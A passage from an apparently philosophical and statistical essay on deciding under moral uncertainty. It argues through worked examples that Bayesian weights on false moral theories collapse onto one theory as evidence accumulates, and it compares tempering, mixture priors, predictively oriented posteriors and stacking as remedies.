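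To have a credence of 0.6 in a full set of answers to 100 independent moral questions, you would need to be about 99.5% sure of each answer. Real people are not nearly that sure. At 95% each, your credence in the full set would be about 0.006. So when a philosopher reports a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, "utilitarianism" must stand for a large group of complete theories that disagree about what welfare is, whose welfare counts and how to treat risk.

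Groups can enter the sum for MEC, much as the hailstorm could enter the passenger's calculation although it might have been light or heavy. The choiceworthiness of an option $A$ for a group $G$ is the average over its members:

$$CW_G(A)=\sum_{t\in G} C(t\mid G)\,CW_t(A)$$

Here $C(t\mid G)$ is the credence in the complete theory $t$, supposing that some theory in the group is correct. The passenger had only two kinds of storm to consider, but a utilitarian would need credences over an enormous number of theories, almost none of which anyone has spelled out. In practice people pick one familiar version to represent the group, which again raises the question of whether the correct theory is on the list.

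*Ethical theories as methods of ethics* describes consequentialism and contractualism as frameworks whose versions can match very different views about what is right. If the versions of consequentialism cover every view, a list of all of them must include the correct one. But the chapter concludes that the frameworks can't be true or false, and that different moral problems may suit different frameworks. A framework compatible with every verdict about what Harry should have for dinner also doesn't help him choose.

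A complete list of moral theories also creates a mathematical problem. Côté (2023) proves in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal definitions of a moral theory. Côté concludes that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must then have "pathological" results.

An average over an infinite list of theories may not exist. Suppose your credences in the theories are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the theories give some option the scores −2, +4, −8 and so on. Multiplying each score by its credence gives −1, +1, −1 and so on. The running total alternates endlessly between −1 and 0, so the option has no expected choiceworthiness, even though the credences add up to 1 and every score is finite.

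Defenders of MEC can avoid this by leaving out theories that don't assign comparable amounts of choiceworthiness, as MacAskill and Ord do. That is a sensible way to limit a paper, but it may exclude the correct moral theory, which might only rank options or treat some of them as incomparable. A list broad enough to be sure of including the correct theory may therefore have no average.

### Credence for theories nobody has thought of

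A more modest response is to keep the short list and add a "none of the above" entry, which statisticians call a *catch-all*. Harry could lower his credence that animals matter from 0.2 to 0.15 and his credence that they don't from 0.8 to 0.6, which leaves 0.25 for theories he has never heard of.

This is more honest, but he then has to put the catch-all into the sum. The meat gets 0.15 × (−40) = −6 from his two theories and the vegetarian dish gets 0.6 × (−5) = −3. Let $d$ be the average amount by which the unknown theories favour the meat. The meat's total minus the vegetarian dish's total is then

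$$-6-(-3)+0.25\,d=-3+0.25\,d$$

If $d$ is greater than 12, Harry should order the meat. Otherwise the vegetarian dish is at least as good. But $d$ depends on theories that nobody has formulated, and nobody has lined up its scale with the other two. If Harry leaves the catch-all out of the sum, he in effect sets $d$ to 0.

History gives some reason to doubt that zero is the neutral choice for $d$, even though for any unknown theory that favours the meat we can imagine another that favours the vegetables just as strongly. In most of Williams's examples, people gave too little weight to the interests of slaves, foreigners, women or prisoners. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, they are more likely to count against the meat. But Williams also warns that a society can make terrible mistakes in both directions, so his examples give us a reason to lean against the meat, but hardly a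 way to calculate $d$.

The catch-all has a similar gap when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each entry on the list, and "none of the above" doesn't imply one. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose "open-minded Bayesianism", which leaves the catch-all's probabilities unspecified and gives each newly formulated hypothesis a share of the catch-all's probability. This works well for comparing the hypotheses already on the list, because the unknown numbers cancel out of the ratios. Harry can still say that "animals don't matter" is four times as probable as "animals matter", but he can't say which dish has the higher total, because $d$ doesn't cancel.

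We also can't safely assume that the ratios stay fixed when the list grows. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, philosophers who study how people should respond to possibilities they had not been aware of, argue that rationality doesn't in general require them to. Suppose Harry thinks animals don't matter because morality is an agreement and pigs can't make agreements. He then hears of a theory on which trustees can agree on behalf of those who can't. He has observed nothing new about pigs, but his reason for the old theory now looks weaker, so its probability should probably fall by a larger proportion than those of the other theories he already knew.

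All of this assumes that Harry thinks one of his two theories might be true. For someone who regards every listed theory as a simplification, the catch-all is useless. The catch-all would have to take practically all the probability, as Sprenger (2019) points out for highly idealised statistical models in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*. The listed hypotheses would then get 0 or nearly 0, both before and after any evidence, and we could not tell the better ones from the worse.

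### What a credence of 0.6 in a false theory could mean

The axioms of probability imply that a hypothesis you know to be false has a probability of 0. Scientists routinely ignore this. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference (Vassend 2018)* discusses attempts to predict a tropical storm's highest wind speed from its lowest air pressure. Researchers choose among simple equations that rest on physically impossible assumptions, so they know that every candidate is false. They still give the candidates positive probabilities, because a probability of 0 would rule all of them out from the start. Vassend asks what those probabilities can mean.

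The question is at least as pressing for MEC. If every theory on the list has a credence of 0, every option has an expected choiceworthiness of 0, so MEC permits all of them.

To compare the possible answers, suppose Maya has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but could instead spend the day at a food bank, where she would do more good. She is considering two moral theories. On the welfare theory, only total welfare matters, and breaking the promise is better than keeping it by 5. On the constraint theory, only keeping promises matters, and breaking this one is worse than keeping it by 6. Maya gives the welfare theory a weight of 0.6 and the constraint theory a weight of 0.4, though she is sure that neither is exactly right.

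Suppose that, unknown to her, welfare and promises both count in full. The true choiceworthiness of breaking the promise is then 5 − 6 = −1.

| | Welfare theory (0.6) | Constraint theory (0.4) | Weighted sum | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the promise | 5 | −6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Keep the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum favours breaking the promise, and Maya ought to keep it.

Vassend proposes that the probability of a hypothesis can be the probability that it is closer to the truth than anything else on the list. Some hypothesis is usually closest even when all of them are false, so these probabilities can add up to 1. They are only comparative, so the closest theory on a bad list may still be far from the truth. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, finds it hard to fit an absolute notion of approximate truth into Bayesian inference. Niiniluoto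 (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, thinks the proposal is basically right but needs technical corrections.

To say which hypothesis is closest, we need a measure of distance, and Vassend argues that the right measure depends on what we want. Suppose we have to use a straight line to approximate the curve relating pressure and wind speed. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms will want the line whose largest error is smallest, which rules out some very steep lines. If we only wanted a line that is exactly right for at least one pressure, steep lines would be good candidates, because they are more likely to cross the curve somewhere.

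Maya has the same problem. Suppose only one in ten of her choices involves a promise, and the welfare at stake averages 2 and never exceeds 5. The welfare theory is exactly right in nine choices out of ten and off by 6 in the other, so its average error is 0.6. The constraint theory always leaves out the welfare at stake, so its average error is 2. The welfare theory is therefore closer to the truth by average error, but the constraint theory is closer by largest error, since it is never off by more than 5.

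An engineer can choose between these measures by thinking about what the building is for. To make the same choice, Maya would have to decide whether one large moral error is worse than many small ones. That is a moral question, and her two theories may well disagree about it.

Even with a measure in place, the probability of being closest is the wrong weight for an expectation. Vassend's paper is about the meaning of the probabilities, but the consequence for decisions is easy to work out. Let $p_i$ be the probability that theory $i$ is closest, and let $e_i(A)$ be the average amount by which the true choiceworthiness of $A$ would differ from theory $i$'s score if it were. Then the expected true choiceworthiness is

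$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl[CW_i(A)+e_i(A)\bigr]$$

MEC leaves out the terms $e_i(A)$. This is harmless if they add the same amount to every option, or if they are small compared with the gap between the options. For breaking the promise, they are −6 for the welfare theory and +5 for the constraint theory. Including them gives 0.6 × (5 − 6) + 0.4 × (−6 + 5) = −1, which is correct. Leaving them out gives 0.6, which is wrong, and the error grows as Maya learns more. If she became certain, correctly, that the welfare theory has the smallest average error, her sum would rise to 5.

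Vassend notes a related problem in statistics. A hypothesis about wind speed implies probabilities for the measurements, but the statement that this hypothesis is the best available doesn't imply any. Vassend avoids this by attaching the probability to the hypothesis itself. That doesn't help Maya, because the welfare theory can be the closest one on her list while its score for breaking a promise is badly wrong.

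Sprenger treats a probability in an idealised model as the degree of belief you would have in a hypothesis if you supposed that one of the model's hypotheses was true. Maya's 0.6 would then mean that, supposing one of her two theories is correct, she is 60% confident that it is the welfare theory.

This gives the weighted sum a clear meaning, as the expected choiceworthiness of an option under that supposition, but it doesn't settle what Maya should do. Let $q$ be her probability that one of the two theories is exactly right, and suppose that, if neither is, the expected choiceworthiness of breaking the promise is −1. The overall expected choiceworthiness of breaking it is then $0.6q-(1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.625. Maya's $q$ is 0, so the sum she calculated should have no influence on her choice, unless it happens to resemble the expected choiceworthiness if neither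 theory is true.

Sprenger thinks a forecaster should adjust the output of an idealised statistical model before relying on it, but leaves open how to do this in general. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone likewise won't simply trust the result, because air resistance matters too. The engineer at least knows which force the calculation ignored and roughly how strong it is. If Maya knew as much about what her theories leave out, she could write down a better theory.

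The hypothetical reading also gives Maya little reason to choose 0.6 over another number. The 10-cent bet on the thousandth digit of π made sense because the digit would settle it. The matching bet here would cost 60 cents, pay $1 if the welfare theory is true, and refund Maya if both theories are false. Since she is sure that both are false, she expects a refund whatever she pays, and would be just as happy to pay 99 cents. Sprenger accepts that supposing the model to be true doesn't single out one rational set of prior probabilities, and sees that as a normal part of subjective Bayesianism. But a moral choice differs from the bet, because nobody will undo what happens on Saturday if both theories turn out to be false.

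Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent if we evaluate the supposition in the nearest possible world where a theory on the list is true. The theory that is true in that world is the one closest to the truth in our world. If this is right, the points above about the choice of measure also apply here.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue for treating a Bayesian model as a set of working assumptions, comparing its predictions with the data, and changing it when the two don't fit. They don't need to treat a model's posterior probability as a degree of belief that the model is true. If Maya took this approach, her 0.6 would be a setting in a formula, and she would keep it for as long as the formula gave good answers.

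If usefulness is all that matters, it isn't obvious why Maya should average the theories at all. People who study water model it as a continuous fluid for waves and as particles for ink, instead of averaging the two models. Maya could likewise use the welfare theory when no promise is involved and the constraint theory when one is. She would always choose correctly in this example, but only because the welfare at stake never exceeds 5. If breaking the promise would save someone's life, both considerations would matter at once, and she would ignore one of them by using a single theory.

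A weighted sum takes both into account. Suppose the welfare theory has weight $w$, the constraint theory has weight $1-w$, and breaking the promise would increase welfare by $g$. By the weighted sum, breaking the promise is better when $wg$ is greater than $6(1-w)$. In truth, Maya should break it only when $g$ is greater than 6, and the two conditions match for every $g$ only if $w$ is 0.5. With a weight of 0.6, the sum gives the wrong answer when $g$ is between 4 and 6. The welfare theory alone does much worse, because it gives the wrong answer for every gain below 6.

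Adding up the scores of false theories can therefore be justified, but the justification doesn't depend on the probability that either theory is true. The right weight here is 0.5 because welfare and promises both count in full, and it would stay at 0.5 even if Maya became surer that the welfare theory was closer to the truth. But she can't look up what a promise is really worth, so to find that weight she would need cases where she could trust the answer without relying on either theory.

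## What evidence does to Bayesian weights when every theory listed is false

Maya could look for such cases among her own moral reactions. She would imagine different acts, note how right or wrong each one seems, and adjust her weights by Bayes' rule, as Hänni and Popper propose. If one of her two theories were exactly true, its weight would approach 1 and she could ignore the other. Both are false, but one of the weights will approach 1 anyway, and her choices may get worse as it does.

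### How the log odds add up

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show the mechanism with a fair coin and two models of it. One model gives heads a 40% chance and the other 60%, so they are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60% model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the change in the odds depends only on how many more heads than tails come up. With equal starting weights, a surplus of 12 heads puts more than 99% of the weight on the 60% model, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

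Surpluses of that size, in either direction, are normal in a thousand tosses. After a thousand tosses, both models have probabilities between 1% and 99% in only 27% of runs, and after a million tosses, in fewer than 1%. The tosses contain no evidence for one model over the other, yet someone who follows Bayes' rule almost always ends up nearly certain of one of them.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For two models that treat the observations $y_1,\dots,y_n$ as independent,

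$$\log\frac{p(M_1\mid y)}{p(M_2\mid y)}=\log\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_2(y_i)}$$

The left side is the *log odds*. The prior enters once, and every observation adds one more term.

To see where the sum is heading, we need a measure of how far a model is from the truth. Let $g$ be the process that really produces the data. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a model $p$ from $g$ is

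$$D(g\,\|\,p)=E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(Y)}{p(Y)}\right]$$

For each observation, we divide its probability under the true process by its probability under the model, then take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms over observations drawn from the true process is 0 if the model matches that process and positive otherwise.

The average term in the log odds is $E_g[\log p_1(Y)]-E_g[\log p_2(Y)]$. Subtracting each of these from $E_g[\log g(Y)]$ gives the two divergences, so the average term equals $D(g\,\|\,p_2)-D(g\,\|\,p_1)$. By the law of large numbers, the observed average approaches this value, and after many observations

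$$\text{log odds}\approx\log\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}+n\,\bigl[D(g\,\|\,p_2)-D(g\,\|\,p_1)\bigr]$$

If the first model is even slightly closer to the truth, the bracket is positive, and multiplying it by a large enough $n$ outweighs any prior that isn't 0 or 1. Because the bracket contains only the difference between the divergences, two terrible models lead to the same certainty as two excellent ones whose divergences differ by the same amount.

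*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values even if the model is false. If the set contains several values, the posterior may never settle on one of them, as with the two equally wrong coins. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single value. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved for a much larger class of models, again under conditions, that the posterior gathers near the distributions that diverge least from the truth among those the prior allows.

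Bayesian model averaging (BMA) moves weight toward the model that best fits the data, not toward a good mixture. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection" because it spreads the weight only while the data can't tell the models apart. In Minka's example, points on a page belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each circle is treated as a hypothesis about the class, and a majority vote of the three is always right. But one circle fits the data slightly better, so BMA moves its weight onto that circle, and accuracy on new points falls as the training data grow. Minka adds that the same would happen even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

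### Maya's weights after twenty judgments

The same thing can happen with moral theories. The following numbers are invented and replace the earlier ones for Maya. Each case is an act with a welfare gain $x$ and a constraint violation $z$, such as a broken promise. Across cases, $x$ and $z$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Not acting scores 0. Suppose that the true choiceworthiness of an act is $0.6x-0.4z$, and that Maya's intuition about it equals the truth plus random noise with a variance of 1.

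The welfare theory predicts that her intuition will be $x$, and the constraint theory predicts that it will be $-z$, each with the same noise. The divergence between two bell curves with a variance of 1 is half the squared distance between their centres.

| | Prediction | Prediction minus truth | Mean squared misfit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | $x$ | $0.4(x+z)$ | 0.32 | 0.16 |
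| Constraint theory | $-z$ | $-0.6(x+z)$ | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The expected log odds for the welfare theory therefore grow by 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2 with each case. An act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ does some good but badly violates a constraint. Its true choiceworthiness is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so Maya shouldn't do it. The act scores 1 on the welfare theory and −2 on the constraint theory. If she starts with even credences and her log odds grow at exactly the expected rate, MEC gives the following results.

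| Judgments | Log odds | Odds for the welfare theory | Its credence | Expected choiceworthiness of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.69 | +0.07 |
| 20 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | +0.95 |
| 50 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 | +1.00 |

With no evidence, MEC correctly recommends that she not act. After four judgments, it wrongly recommends that she go ahead, and further evidence only strengthens that recommendation. Her intuitions are exactly right on average, so they are not the cause of the error.

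This act is not unusual. At even credences, the weighted sum differs from the true choiceworthiness by a mean squared error of 0.02 and gives the wrong choice for about 6% of acts. Once all the weight is on the welfare theory, the error is 0.32 and the choice is wrong for about 19% of acts. A credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory would make the sum exactly right, but the credence keeps rising past that value as evidence accumulates.

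### Confident too early

The table describes an average run, but individual runs vary a lot. After 20 judgments the log odds have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 6.4. Maya would be more than 99% sure of the welfare theory in about 45% of runs, and more than 99% sure of the constraint theory, which is further from the truth, in about 8%. So in slightly over half of runs, 20 noisy judgments make her almost certain of a false theory. The chance that MEC recommends the wrong choice about the act in the table is about 69% after 20 judgments, 82% after 50 and 97% after 200.

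Yang and Zhu found the same pattern when one coin model is only a little less wrong than the other. If the models give a fair coin a 42% and a 60% chance of heads, the 42% model eventually wins. But after a thousand tosses, the 60% model still has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of runs. They say the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only when the two models err in opposite directions, so comparing 40% with 42% causes no such trouble. Maya's theories meet this condition, because whenever one overrates an act, the other underrates it (third column of the first table).

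Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why researchers who use Bayes' rule to work out from DNA how species are related often get probabilities close to 100%, even for family trees that contradict each other. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions in the DNA. Every tree in these comparisons is paired with an unrealistic account of how DNA changes, so all the models are wrong, though the one with the true tree is usually less wrong. In one of their simulations, with sequences of 10,000 positions, the analysis rejected the true tree at the 1% level in 25% of datasets and accepted a wrong one in 16.6%.

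Bayes' rule assumes that one of the models is true, so one could blame this on the user who left out the true model. Yang and Zhu think this position may be legitimate, but they don't want a method to be so sensitive to its assumptions. This defense is even weaker in ethics, where nobody knows how to put the true theory on the list.

A better defence of the Bayesian weights is that they keep Maya from doing much worse than the better of the two theories. If she starts with even credences, her averaged prediction gives any sequence of intuitions at least half the probability that the better theory gives it. Her total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gives the sequence, so it can exceed the better theory's by at most log 2, or about 0.69. But the weights don't help her do better than both theories.

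### When expected choiceworthiness inherits the problem

Following MEC is risky for Maya only if she also updates her credences repeatedly by Bayes' rule, with each theory giving definite probabilities to her intuitions. In the average run, it took only four judgments to change the recommendation, but someone who updates on one or two striking cases will usually still have substantial credence in more than one theory.

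She also has to treat the judgments as independent, because otherwise they wouldn't each add a full term to the sum. And she has to trust them a good deal, because each term would be only a quarter as large if the noise variance under both theories were set at 4 instead of 1.

Many people who think about moral uncertainty probably don't meet these conditions. A philosopher who has considered hundreds of cases and still reports a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism is probably not updating in this way, or else regards most of those cases as repeats. But then the 0.6 has some other source, which we'd need to know before relying on it. The danger is greatest for someone who takes literally the advice to be a good Bayesian about ethics and collects cases diligently.

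### Counting the evidence for less

The simplest repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_\eta(M_k\mid y)\propto p(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)^{\eta}$$

Statisticians call this *tempering*. Setting $\eta=1$ gives ordinary updating, and setting $\eta=0$ leaves the weights unchanged by the evidence. In Maya's case, $\eta$ multiplies every term in the log odds, so a power of 0.25 has the same effect as assuming a noise variance of 4.

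Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, recommend tempering for a worse failure than Maya's, in which the posterior doesn't even find the best single model. In their experiment, half the data points scatter around a flat line and the other half all lie at one spot on it. The candidate models are curves of increasing complexity, and all of them wrongly assume that the scatter is the same everywhere. The flat line is the best of these models and has plenty of prior weight, but after 100 points ordinary Bayesian averaging gives a wiggly curve that predicts badly.

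A mixture of bad curves can match the uneven scatter in the data better than any single curve can, so it gets a good log score even though its average line is poor. Raising the likelihood to a power of about 0.4 made the predictions very good. Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power by drawing one model at random from the posterior at each step and checking how well it predicts the next observation. This favours a posterior concentrated around one good model, which is what they want.

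Tempering protects Maya from premature confidence in the worse theory, but she wants something else. With a power of 0.25, her chance of being more than 99% sure of the constraint theory stays below 0.5%, however many judgments she makes. But her expected log odds in favor of the better theory still grow by 0.05 per case, reaching the equivalent of 55 to 1 after 80 judgments instead of 20. With any fixed power above 0, she eventually becomes almost certain of the better theory.

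McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove a general version of this for models with adjustable parameters. Once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, all powers within any fixed range above 0 give practically the same predictions. They agree that tempering can help in small samples. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists practical advice on choosing the power as an open question. It also finds that one standard large-sample result fails when the power is as small as about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

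Maya's odds keep growing unless the power shrinks even faster, in proportion to $1/n$. With a power of $c/n$, the log odds settle at $0.2c$, as if she had made only $c$ judgments. That prevents the collapse, but the final weight then depends on $c$, which she can't determine from her judgments.

Discounting correlated evidence is more principled and has a similar result. A crude method is to count every four similar judgments as one, but this again only slows the growth. A more careful method is to include in each theory errors that recur from case to case. Suppose that, under both theories, Maya's intuitions may consistently give too much or too little weight to welfare and to constraints, and that each of these two distortions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$.

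After many judgments, she knows that her intuitions follow $0.6x-0.4z$. If the welfare theory is true, they should have followed $x$, so both of her weights are off by 0.4. If the constraint theory is true, they should have followed $-z$, so both are off by 0.6. Smaller distortions are more probable, which favours the welfare theory, but only by a fixed amount:

$$\text{log odds}\to\frac{(0.6^2+0.6^2)-(0.4^2+0.4^2)}{2\tau^2}=\frac{0.2}{\tau^2}$$

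More judgments of the same kind don't change this limit, because each theory can already explain the whole pattern as a bias. Hänni and Popper similarly suggest that intuition may go wrong along only a limited number of independent dimensions, perhaps twenty or so. Once a theory specifies which dimensions are faulty, new intuitions of the predicted kind no longer count against it.

This does prevent runaway certainty, but the resulting weights needn't be good ones. With $\tau=1$ the odds level off at 1.2 to 1 and MEC gives the right answer about the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$, while with $\tau=0.5$ they level off at 2.2 to 1 and MEC gives the wrong answer. Whether MEC gets this act right therefore depends on how biased Maya thinks she is, and her view of that was never meant to determine how the theories should be mixed.

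Correlation may not be the main problem. Biologists had blamed their extreme probabilities on treating neighbouring DNA positions as independent. Yang and Zhu point out that the probabilities should then be more extreme in genes, where positions depend on each other more, than in the stretches between genes, but the evidence suggests the opposite. In Maya's case, the weights collapsed even though the noise was independent.

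### Asking about the mixture

Minka proposes keeping Bayes' rule but changing the list of hypotheses. We suppose that some linear combination of the original hypotheses produced the data, rather than just one of them, and put a prior on the combinations. With the three circles, this leads to the majority vote. For Maya, each $w$ between 0 and 1 gives a separate hypothesis, under which her intuitions follow $wx-(1-w)z$. Her estimate of $w$ then converges to 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.16 after 20 judgments and 0.10 after 50.

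This works because the list now includes the true theory. Each value of $w$ defines a moral theory on which welfare and constraints both matter in fixed proportions, so Maya has made the problem M-closed by thinking of better theories. Yao and colleagues also think it ideal to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, but warn that this can take a lot of conceptual and computational effort. It was easy here because both theories score acts on the same scale using two known quantities. A theory that contains both utilitarianism and contractualism as special cases would be much harder to build, and the true theory might still not be among the versions it allows.

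A newer proposal leaves the candidates alone and changes what the weights are for. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from a way of writing Bayes' rule as a minimisation. With two theories and a weight $w$ on the first, the Bayesian posterior is the $w$ that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[w\log p_1(y_i)+(1-w)\log p_2(y_i)\bigr]+\frac{\text{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}$$

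The first part is the weighted average of the two theories' log losses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, which fades as $n$ grows. The first part is a straight line in $w$, so its lowest point is at one end. In Maya's example it falls by 0.2 between $w=0$ and $w=1$, so with enough data the minimum of the whole expression must be close to $w=1$, which is the same collapse as before, derived without log odds.

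McLatchie and colleagues move the logarithm outside the average:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\bigl[w\,p_1(y_i)+(1-w)\,p_2(y_i)\bigr]+\frac{\text{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}$$

Now the first part is the log loss of the mixture. It is a curve, and its lowest point can lie in the middle. If one of the candidates is true, the weight still goes to that candidate. If all are false and a mixture predicts better than any of them, the weights settle on the best mixture and stay there. For Maya that is a little above 0.6. (It isn't exactly 0.6 because the method mixes two bell curves of possible intuitions, which is slightly different from averaging two scores.)

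The motivation comes from particle physics, whose standard theory fails to predict the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. McLatchie and colleagues remark that more measurements of the same unexplained kind wouldn't make physicists more certain of any version of the theory, whereas a Bayesian posterior would keep narrowing. Similarly, if Maya keeps meeting cases in which broken promises seem wrong despite the good they do, it would be odd for her to become more and more certain that promises count for nothing.

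The proposal has no simple rule for updating the old weights on one new observation, so Maya has to keep all her past judgments and redo the calculation each time. Until recently, the calculation was also hard with many parameters. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) replace the full posterior with a finite number of sample points, so that standard sampling programs can handle it. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of points. They use the method on problems in epidemiology, spatial statistics and nuclear physics. With two moral theories there is only one number to find, so a spreadsheet would be enough.

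A larger change is that the weights are no longer credences. A weight of 0.6 on the welfare theory would mean roughly that it accounts best for 60% of Maya's judgments. Le and Clarke use the term "pseudo-belief" for a prior weight on a model that nobody takes to be true, meaning how much one would rely on the model for prediction before seeing any data. The predictively oriented posterior also scores the mixture on the same judgments that set its weights and relies on the prior to limit overfitting, whereas stacking scores each judgment with predictions made without using that judgment.

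## How stacking chooses weights, and what the experiments show

Models usually predict the data behind them better than they predict anything new. Choosing weights by how well each model fits its own data would therefore reward overfitting. Stacking avoids this by scoring every model on observations that played no part in its fitting. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Remove one observation and fit each model to the rest.
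2. Use each fitted model to predict the missing observation.
3. Put that observation back, and repeat the first two steps for all the others.
4. Find the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make the combined predictions score best.

The forecaster then refits every model to all the data and uses the weights from step 4 for new cases.

Suppose a taxi ride costs \$4 plus \$1 per kilometre, but a visitor doesn't know this. The visitor has one model in which every ride costs the same and another in which the fare is proportional to distance. Four rides of 2, 4, 6 and 8 km have cost \$6, \$8, \$10 and \$12. If the models are fitted without the 2 km ride and then used to predict its fare, the flat-fare model predicts \$10, the average of the other three fares. The proportional model predicts \$3.24, because the rate that best fits the other three is \$1.62 per kilometre.

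| Ride | Fare | Flat-fare prediction | Proportional prediction | Flat-fare error | Proportional error | Stacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 6 | 10.00 | 3.24 | +4.00 | −2.76 | +0.05 |
| 4 km | 8 | 9.33 | 6.46 | +1.33 | −1.54 | −0.35 |
| 6 km | 10 | 8.67 | 10.00 | −1.33 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| 8 km | 12 | 8.00 | 14.86 | −4.00 | +2.86 | +0.01 |

The stacked errors come from the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors:

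$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i-\sum_k w_k\,\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)\Bigr)^2$$

Here $\hat f_k^{(-i)}(x_i)$ is model $k$'s prediction for observation $i$ after fitting to the other observations. The weights are about 0.42 for the flat fare and 0.58 for the proportional one. The mean squared error is 8.89 for the flat fare, 4.54 for the proportional fare and 0.11 for the mixture. Refitting both models to all four rides gives a combined formula of \$3.74 plus \$0.97 per kilometre, which is close to the true formula although both models are badly wrong.

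Leaving rides out matters more if the visitor adds a third model, a notebook that lists the past fare for each distance already travelled. The notebook fits all four rides perfectly, so it would get all the weight if the visitor scored it on those rides. When a ride is left out, the notebook has no entry for that distance and can't predict the fare.

### Why errors cancel

For any one case, let $\bar f=\sum_k w_k f_k$ be the combined prediction. Then

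$$(\bar f-y)^2=\sum_k w_k(f_k-y)^2-\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

The first sum is the weighted average of the models' squared errors, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. The mixture's squared error is therefore never higher than that average, and it can be lower than the best model's if the predictions differ enough. On the 2 km ride, both sums are about 11.09, so almost no error remains.

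Disagreement helps because the models err in opposite directions. If both had overestimated every fare, no weighted average could have been more accurate on any ride than the model with the smaller error. Maya's two theories are an ideal pair in this respect because they always err in opposite directions.

### Combining whole distributions

A single number is often not enough for a forecast. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues extended stacking to predictive distributions, which say how probable each possible outcome is. Their preferred version maximises the average log score:

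$$\max_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

The term $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$ is the probability (or density) that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after being fitted to all the other observations. A mixture scores well if it gives high probability to what happened. The log score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real probabilities. Yao and colleagues allow other proper scores, and say the choice should depend on what the forecast is for.

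Refitting every model without each observation in turn can take a lot of computation. One of Yao and colleagues' examples has eight models and 3,020 observations, which would require 24,160 fits. They instead fit each model once, which produces a large sample of plausible parameter values. To imitate removing an observation, they give more weight to the parameter values that made it improbable, which undoes its influence on the fit. If a diagnostic shows that this approximation is unreliable for some observation, they refit the model without that observation.

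### Where the method came from

The computer scientist David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and the statistician Leo Breiman studied how to constrain the weights in 1996. Neither justified the constraints from first principles, as the statistician Merlise Clyde points out in a comment published with the 2018 version of the paper, but the constraints seemed to work. In 2003 Bertrand Clarke compared stacking with BMA when the error in the models is too large to ignore. Yao and colleagues cite his comparison as showing that stacking typically does better on squared error, which they find unsurprising because BMA doesn't aim to minimise it.

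For years this looked like a useful trick from outside Bayesian statistics. Le and Clarke gave it a Bayesian justification. Let $a(y)$ be the combined prediction from all the data, $a(y_{-i})$ the one made without observation $i$, and $\ell$ the loss from a wrong prediction. They proved, under some conditions, that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(y_i,a(y_{-i})\bigr)-E\bigl[\ell\bigl(y_{n+1},a(y)\bigr)\mid y\bigr]\to 0$$

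With enough data, the average loss on the left-out observations approaches the expected loss on the next one, so the stacking weights are the ones a Bayesian would choose to minimise expected loss. The proofs cover squared, absolute and logarithmic loss.

These results apply to M-complete problems. Under Le and Clarke's strict definition, an M-open problem has no true process over which to take the expectation, so the results have no clear meaning there, although people still use the method. It also matters whether the next case resembles the old ones. In their reply to the published comments, Yao and colleagues say that the key assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. They recommend giving some old observations more weight than others if the forecaster knows how the future mix of cases will differ.

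### Eight wrong bell curves

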